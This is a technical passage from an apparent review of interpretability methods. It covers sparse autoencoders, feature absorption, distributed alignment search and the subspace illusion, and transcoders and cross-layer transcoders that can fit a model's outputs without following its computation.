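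An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, since it would fail to change Paris's location but leave everything else intact. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore a poor result. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the test barely distinguished them.

The soft-frozen version comes closest to the trained one, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a target perpendicular to the starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The features can therefore learn a good deal within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with such a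 target, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

Their test on artificial data is more convincing because the right answer is known. It shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while finding almost none of the true directions. They generated 100-dimensional vectors, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features each. Three types explained about 67% of the variance, yet one of them matched only 3 of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

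Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and recommend reporting the gap between an SAE and a random baseline on each measure. The gap would show how much of a score comes from training, but not that the features are the model's own units, since a feature like "blue square" could beat every random baseline.

### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE found the one true list of a model's features, a second SAE trained on the same data should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize their weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by encoder and once by decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine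 similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across random seeds. Smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M shared 42%, and when Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. SAEs with the original ReLU and sparsity penalty learned more consistent features across seeds than TopK SAEs, the type that did best on the artificial data.

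Features that appeared under only one seed were harder to explain on average, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart under the other seed was unrelated. Such a feature may well be real, since a model could have far more features than the dictionary can hold, and each run would then find a different selection. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

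Agreement between runs isn't proof either. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different seeds and found that features in one closely matched features in the other, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that the features aren't just an accident of the SAE. But both transformers learned from the same text, so features that come from the text would also recur. Low similarity can also go unnoticed. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, when compute is limited, reconstruction can seem to have stopped improving while the similarity between seeds is within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries.

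### Splitting and absorption

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest SAE, with 512 features, one feature fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In an SAE with 4,096 features, that feature had split into three: one mostly for letters in base64, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

The finer distinctions that splitting produces can be real. The digit feature, for example, gives a much lower score to another digit as the next token. The model's tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single digit is never followed by another, and the model had evidently learned this.

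Absorption is more serious. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in one SAE for Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires there, and its direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component is about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

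The researchers then asked the model for the word's first letter. Ablating the "short" feature affected the answer far more than ablating any other feature. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

The cause is the same as with the blue square. Every "short" begins with S, so the SAE can represent both facts with one activation instead of two. Chanin and colleagues proved that this lowers the loss when one feature occurs only together with another. In a toy model with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one depended on another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

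Absorption introduces false structure that is hard to notice. Someone who reads the features literally would conclude that the model has a detector for words that begin with S, except "short", but that exception comes from the SAE. A hidden exception could matter a great deal in a feature that is supposed to detect deception.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, so replacing x with x̂ makes the model's predictions worse. Researchers usually report the share of the loss recovered. They calculate it as in causal scrubbing, but their baseline is the model's loss with the activations set to zero. Bricken and colleagues' SAE with 4,096 features recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

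Here too, the percentage depends on how bad the baseline is. Zeroing the residual stream of a large model removes nearly all the information it uses to predict the next token. If that raised the loss from 2.7 to 10.7, an SAE that recovered 95% of the difference would still add 0.4 to the loss. The typical probability of the right token would drop from about one in 15 to one in 22. The missing 5% may also include the computation that someone wants to explain.

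Many experiments avoid the damage by adding the error x − x̂ back in, as Chanin and colleagues do. This leaves the model's output unchanged, but it would do so with any dictionary, even a random one. Any information in the error term reaches the output without passing through a feature, so an explanation in terms of features has to leave it out.

### Features with verified effects

The best evidence for SAE features is their effect on the model's output, which is an independent check because the SAE's training loss contains nothing about later layers. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the feature fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Ablating the feature made Arabic tokens less likely. When the researchers fixed it at its highest observed value, the model generated text that matched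 their interpretation, even after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature.

The researchers had picked this feature partly because it was easy to test, and the model has only one layer. A causal effect shows that a feature's direction carries information the model uses, which a readable label can't show, but it doesn't prove that the feature is one of the model's units. In a model that handles colour and shape separately, ablating a "blue square" feature would still remove both the blue and the square, as its label predicts.

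Some features that looked like artefacts have turned out to be real. SAEs are supposed to produce features that rarely fire, yet some fire on more than a tenth of tokens. Researchers suspected that these dense features, or latents, were a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions of the dense features from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, and the new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect, so the dense ones reflect something in the activations.

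Sun and colleagues ablated the directions of some dense features to test whether the model uses them. Ablating one direction strongly affected how uncertain the model was about the next token. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the rescaling step before the output, which suggests that the direction acts partly through that step. The SAE still adds some structure of its own. Dense features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, probably because a feature's activation can't be negative, so the SAE uses two features to represent one quantity that can go up or down in the model.

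### Training on the model's output

Causal tests check features after the SAE has been trained. End-to-end training builds a similar check into the loss by comparing the model's output with and without the SAE's reconstruction in place. This loss heavily penalizes errors in directions that later layers rely on but does not penalize errors in directions they ignore, a difference the reconstruction term does not account for.

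Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) end to end, with a loss based on the model's outputs, doesn't remove the sparsity penalty's incentive to invent features. Features for the four combinations of colour and shape reconstruct every activation exactly, so they leave the output unchanged, and only one has to be active where the model's own units need two. A loss based on outputs can also reward a reconstruction that makes later layers compute the right answer in a different way. The Apollo Research post lists end-to-end SAEs among the promising approaches, along with dictionaries that model a layer's computation, but expresses doubt that any public method in its basic form can handle all of the post's counterexamples.

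## How flexible mappings let one network fit many explanations, from 2023

With an SAE, researchers get directions first and then try to work out what each one means. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which reverses that order. The researcher proposes an algorithm, then searches a layer's activations for the directions that represent one of its variables, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The result is a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's values. Because DAS learns this mapping from examples, a good fit may come from the mapping's flexibility rather than from how the network works.

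### Learning a direction

DAS uses interchange interventions, which carry activations from a source input over to a base input, but only along a single direction, a vector v of length 1:

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The patch replaces the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. DAS finds v in three steps, which it repeats many times:

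1. Run the algorithm on a base input, but give the variable its value from a source input. Record the answer.
2. Run the network on the base input with the patch along v.
3. Adjust v by gradient descent so that the network's answer moves closer to the algorithm's.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that the network and the algorithm stay fixed and only the alignment between them changes. If a variable needs several directions, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation space and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Boundless DAS, a later version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer.

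The original experiments found perfect alignments for two variables, one recording whether two things were equal and the other whether one word's meaning entailed another's. But when the researchers examined the representation of entailment, they found that it broke down into parts that recorded which words were present. The perfect alignment hadn't shown that the network treats entailment as a single variable.

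The training signal also rewards any direction that changes the output in the right way when patched, whether or not the network uses that direction in an ordinary run.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can go wrong. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b. Activation a is 1 if Mary comes first in the sentence and −1 if John does, but no later layer uses it. Changing b would change the output, but b is 0 on every input. Suppose also that (a, b) is (−1, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the source input.

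| Patch | Patched activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a only | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
| b only | (−1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Both | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Along v = (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Changed |

The source's component along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the base. A difference in a, which the network ignores, has therefore changed b, which is normally constant. Someone who tried only this patch would conclude that the direction carries the order of the names.

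Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to look for the order of the names in an MLP between the heads that detect the repeated name and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. It has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. For comparison, Makelov's team also searched the residual stream just after the MLP.

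| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that later layers can't read, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without the part that the name movers ignore. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the test sentences had new names, objects and templates. What the MLP had learned doesn't explain it either, because when the researchers replaced its weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger.

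Makelov and colleagues saw the same pattern with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, a patch along one MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. This also helps explain why ROME, an older method that changes a fact by editing one MLP's weights, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. They showed that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble interventions along a single direction, and that these depend heavily on the ignored dimensions. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

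### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, thought this evidence was weak and replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, a direction that flips 4% of answers has failed to find the variable. They added that the logit difference can fall by half without changing behaviour, for instance if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. The experiment on facts also fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which they would not endorse. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the first point, arguing that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the same signal, so a part matters if changing it removes half the logit difference, and changing three such parts together would flip the answer.

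The two sides disagree more deeply about what counts as an illusion. Both use a toy network that turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so its output equals x. With a base input of x = 1 and a source input of x = 5, patching the third activation gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. Makelov and colleagues regard the first patch as genuine and the second as an illusion.

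Wu and colleagues applied the test from the GPT-2 experiment to the genuine direction. They removed the part that the output ignores, and the patched output dropped from 5 to 1.8, so the genuine direction failed too. That figure depends on their not rescaling the shortened vector to length 1. With rescaling, both directions give an output of 5 again. Without it, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one only 20%. Neither version of the test picks out the illusory direction in this network, so their objection holds. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the two directions artificial here, because rotating the three activations swaps them.

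Wu and colleagues call such cases a "simple fact about the geometry of representations". Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and nothing forces a real representation to avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore. Even the two-dimensional example can be described without an illusion. Patching along (1, 1) raises b by 1 and patching along (1, −1) lowers it by 1, so perhaps both directions carry the order of the names and normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible. They argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a network should contain such a pair of directions, even an MLP with random weights.

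The two sides mostly agree about the algebra but disagree about the units of explanation. This MLP does nothing for the task if heads and MLPs are the right units, but it contains two opposing signals if any direction can be a unit. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the purpose, because a DAS direction can still be useful for predicting and controlling the model. But Makelov and colleagues have the better argument about what the network does in an ordinary run, because the effect in the two-dimensional example comes entirely from setting b to 1, which no input does.

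*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned patches with a patch of the whole state at the same place. Even the residual-stream direction's effect looks inflated by this standard, since patching that direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole residual stream lowered it by 123.6%.

### Any algorithm in any network

DAS in its original form allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

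- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the mapping can work as a lookup table. Since each input produces distinct activations, the mapping can identify the input and assign whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. A swap then creates a new combination of values, which the mapping can translate back into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. A large enough network that computes n(n+1)/2 would therefore also count as running the loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The theorem covers only variable values that some input can produce, the kind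 researchers use in practice.

The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. In their first task, a network received two pairs of vectors and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. When the mapping was a rotation, this algorithm fitted the early layers of a small trained MLP well and the third layer much worse, which would normally suggest where the network stores the intermediate results. When the mapping was a more flexible one, a reversible neural network, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. With this flexible mapping, the fit exceeded 80% even on an MLP with random weights.

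They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm had one hidden variable, which recorded whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The flexible mapping fitted this algorithm almost perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. It could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which can't do the task even after training. The mapping must therefore have supplied structure that these networks lacked. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

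Two results suggest that not every explanation fits in practice. An algorithm that copies the first vector and computes the rest in one step stayed near 50% under every mapping. The researchers attributed this to the mapping still being too small. The flexible mapping for the language models also did badly when the test sentences used names absent from training. Testing on new material can therefore expose a mapping that has memorised its examples, although it didn't expose the direction in GPT-2's MLP.

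### What linear mappings buy

Restricting the mapping to rotations rules out most of this freedom. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the flexible mapping fitted throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear mapping's score rose along with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they too may learn part of the task.

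The restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions. If a network stores one on a curve, a linear search may miss it and the researcher may wrongly reject a correct algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols using clearly non-linear representations. It also reports that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

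Linear mappings can invent structure too, as the subspace illusion showed. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the problem. It considers one direction along which inputs separate by some property, and a second along which movement changes the output. If the inputs form tight enough groups along the first direction, relative to the distance they have to move along the second, a reversible linear mapping can join the two. The property then appears to control the output, even if the network never connects the property to the output. Neither direction has to be unused or inactive, so the subspace illusion is a special case. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

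To demonstrate this, they invented a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". In Pythia 1B they found a mapping under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model towards the other verb form. The mapping was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates.

Their second case concerns a hypothesis that a researcher might believe, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's proposal that models compute a carried 1 when they add two-digit numbers. In Llama-3.1 8B, rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly freer mapping found one that worked. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal of its two-dimensional space, while the answer rose or fell by ten along the other. In the same analysis of subject-verb agreement, however, each group of inputs already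 lay in the region that produces its own verb form.

They then ablated the two dimensions. Accuracy on additions was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about the same when random dimensions were ablated. Sutter and colleagues note that other parts of the model could have compensated. But the same carry signal could be made to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no account of carrying would predict.

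### How many explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues also looked for ways to read the neurons in their XOR network as logic gates. The 85 perfect sub-networks they found had about 536 consistent readings each on average, or 45,543 in total. The 159 perfect mappings they found covered only two of the 56 algorithms that compute XOR within the allowed depth.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect sub-networks.

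These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations. Adding a connection that has no effect to a perfect sub-network produces another perfect sub-network, and the researchers count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations. But different algorithms also fitted the same network perfectly, so not all of the conflict comes from how the explanations were counted.

Results from 2026 suggest that larger models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. A big model has so many possible sets of edges that some must produce nearly the same output, and if the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, small differences in output don't change the prediction. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models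 from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Researchers disagree about how much these alternatives differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that in Pythia models, circuits with different edges performed the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

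### Choosing among them

One response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, although the two posit different underlying entities. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts any interpretation whose output stays within a set distance of the circuit's, and examines when two of them are equivalent. Accepting several explanations works as long as they agree about whatever one wants to predict or change, but it doesn't help someone who wants to edit a network and has two explanations that point to different neurons.

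Others would prefer the simplest explanation. In the XOR experiments, that criterion still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Penalising complicated mappings raises a related difficulty, because someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler mapping. Researchers had the same argument about probing classifiers and, as Sutter and colleagues observe, never settled it.

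The most concrete proposals restrict the mapping. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, where no earlier part of the network can bypass the patch, and checking which parts write to the direction and which read from it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that vary as independently of one another as possible, instead of those with the largest effect when patched. In the two-dimensional example, this would rule out splitting the space into (1, 1) and (1, −1), because the value along one direction determines the value along the other. Every such restriction is an assumption about how networks store information. *Position* (2026) argues that papers should state these assumptions, including that a patch hasn't activated a dormant circuit.

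Held-out problems remain a useful check on any mapping a researcher allows. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to search two versions of a language model for the carry in four-digit addition. The learned regions took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet swapping their values on new problems gave the right answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other.

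## Transcoders that compute the answer differently from the model, from 2024

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a network. To trace a circuit, researchers also need to know how features before an MLP give rise to features after it. SAEs make this hard, because a typical feature combines a great many neurons and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained a sparse substitute for the MLP itself. Their transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input x and has to predict the MLP's output. Training minimises

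‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction and z_i is the activation of feature i. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output when it does. Leaving aside what passes through attention, feature i in one layer contributes

z_i × (decoder of i · encoder of j)

to the input of feature j in a later layer. Only z_i depends on the text. With SAEs the second factor would depend on it too, because the connection would run through the MLP's neurons. Patching one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames triggers a later feature, but not whether English surnames would trigger it as well. With transcoders, researchers can look this up in the weights.

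Transcoder features were also about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. They called the first term of the loss "faithfulness loss", but it compares only outputs, so it measures behavioural faithfulness for a single layer.

### From activations to computation

Olah thinks that he and others underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE divides up the model's own activations, though it may do so badly, whereas a transcoder replaces the computation that produces them. A transcoder can have readable features and a tiny error on ordinary text and still reach the output by a different method from the model's, which may give different results on unusual text.

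Training limits how far a transcoder's method can diverge from the model's. Each transcoder receives the model's true activations and has to match the output of the same layer, with only one nonlinearity in between. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, where two programs that must hold the same list in memory after every operation probably use the same algorithm. But a transcoder usually has far more features than the MLP has neurons, which leaves room for a different method within a single layer.

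### Memorising a repeated input

Olah built a small example in which this happens. The layer to be explained takes the absolute value of each input number, using two ReLUs:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each x_i is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly the layer's method, with one feature for positive values of each x_i and another for negative values.

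Olah then replaced a fixed share of the training inputs with the same vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder gained a "datapoint feature", which adds

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output (λ is now part of the feature's weights). With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, its activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it adds exactly p, which is the right answer. If only one of the first three numbers isn't zero, p·x is at most 1 and the feature stays off. Meanwhile the ordinary features for those three numbers rotated slightly, so that they no longer fired on p.

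This happens only if the transcoder's training data repeats an input and the loss penalises active features. The penalty matters because memorising p lets one feature replace three. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether the feature appeared. When p made up 5% of the data, memorising it was only just worthwhile.

Real language models memorise some passages, and a transcoder feature for such a passage would be correct. But the absolute-value layer treats p like any other input, so a feature for p describes a mechanism the layer doesn't have. We can't tell the two cases apart by looking at the feature alone.

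### Matching the Jacobian

Small changes to p do distinguish them. In the original layer, raising x_1 by 0.01 raises y_1 by 0.01 and leaves the other outputs alone. If only the datapoint feature is active, with λ = 1, the same change raises y_1, y_2 and y_3 by 0.01 each. The matrix of all these rates of change, ∂y_i/∂x_j, is the layer's Jacobian, J. Olah's proposed remedy is to add a penalty to the loss for differences between the two Jacobians:

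‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖_F²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the true Jacobian and the transcoder's. For the first three numbers in the example, the true Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the transcoder's has 1s everywhere. The six wrong entries give a penalty of 6.

Olah expects slopes to reveal the mechanism because the Jacobian of a ReLU layer depends on which neurons are active and what they connect. The Jacobian is a sum over the active neurons, each contributing its output weights multiplied by its input weights. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes neither the layer's output nor its Jacobian.

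Computing full Jacobians during training would be far too expensive for a language model. Olah uses random vectors instead:

K × E_v ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

Here v is a random vector of length 1, E_v is the average over such vectors, and K is the number of inputs. This expression equals the original penalty because the square of each coordinate of v averages 1/K and the product of two different coordinates averages 0. The vector Jv is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along v, and a computer can calculate it without building the whole matrix.

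With the penalty, the memorising feature disappeared from the toy transcoder, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder can also lower the Jacobian penalty without computing the answer the way the layer does. An active feature contributes its full slope to the Jacobian, however weakly it fires. For example, ReLU(100x_1 − 99.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at x_1 = 1. With an output weight of 0.01, it adds a slope of 1 to the Jacobian but just 0.0001 to the output, and a sparsity penalty proportional to activation barely increases. Olah found that a penalty closer to a count of active features helped a good deal.

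An exact match to the Jacobian would also be undesirable in a model that uses superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When the feature is active, the layer responds strongly along one direction and weakly along about nine others, which are side effects of sharing neurons. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce those side effects. Olah therefore wants the match to be closer but not perfect, which leaves open how close it needs to be.

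In language models the match is currently poor. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians in a middle-to-late layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B and got about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that copy a single MLP neuron, with both encoder and decoder closely aligned to that neuron's weights. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. They also varied more between training runs, so they are the most likely to contain invented structure. But some of them were readable in ways that no neuron was, such as features for particular two-word phrases.

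Part of the mismatch is unavoidable because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features, as Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. With 50 active features, the transcoder's output can change along at most 50 independent directions. The researchers also tried a replacement in which each active component multiplies the whole input by its own matrix. At the same sparsity, it matched the Jacobian of an 18-layer model substantially better than the transcoders did. The transcoders' match seemed to get worse as they grew. Larger transcoders usually have lower reconstruction error, so that error can fall while the Jacobian match gets worse.

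Transcoders can still recover a network's true features better than SAEs do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two in a test network whose true features are known. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's. Training to reproduce what a layer does seems to constrain the features more than training to reproduce an activation.

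### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers in a row, which shows up in ordinary transcoders as a long chain of near-duplicates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, shortened these chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer l is

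ŷ_l = W_{1→l} a_1 + W_{2→l} a_2 + … + W_{l→l} a_l

where a_k holds the feature activations at layer k, and W_{k→l} holds the decoder vectors with which those features write to layer l. Training adds up the squared errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty,

λ Σ_i tanh(c × ‖w_i‖ × a_i)

where w_i is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and c is a constant.

Substituting the CLT for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement using a CLT with 10 million features gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in one layer carry over to the next and grow. *DifFRACT* (2026) similarly replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator with one transcoder each, and the pictures kept their composition but differed in textures and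 small objects.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the CLT's errors by adding the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original model. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the original's output, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only on that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it. As with SAEs, adding back the errors guarantees that the outputs match, so the match is no evidence about the mechanism.

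An attribution graph shows how this local model computes its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens and the corrections, which are called error nodes. The edges into a feature add up to that feature's input. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't explain where their contributions come from. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the tokens rather than to error nodes. On one example prompt it was 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. At worst, error nodes hide everything of interest. When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

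Error nodes mark where the explanation is incomplete but not where it is false, because a shortcut that predicts the MLP's output well leaves no error. This limitation matters more as more researchers use the graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe work at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind that replicates and extends the method.

### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) weaken the safeguard of matching the model one layer at a time, because a feature in an early layer can supply a later layer's output directly, without using anything computed in between. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT's graph showed none of these interactions.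 They write that if the model really works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested the idea on a network whose mechanism they had written by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. Layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

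g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for c and d with g and h. Layer 1 has one neuron, which combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore computes e, f, g and h from the inputs, then computes i from them.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in layer 1. Instead, eight features in layer 0 acted as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and set the matching intermediate values to zero. The CLT therefore represents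 i as computed directly from a, b, c and d. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, also reconstructed the network perfectly, and their layer-1 features read only e, f, g and h.

The shortcut is hard to detect from outputs. A feature that detects (1, −1, 1, −1) could compute ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. The sum of four such features, one for each true case, gives the correct i for every combination of inputs between −1 and 1, including the fractional values absent from the CLT's training data. The two methods give different results only outside that range. For example, with a = 2, b = −0.5 and c = d = 0, the network gives 0.5 and the four features give 0.

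### Why extra decoders are cheap

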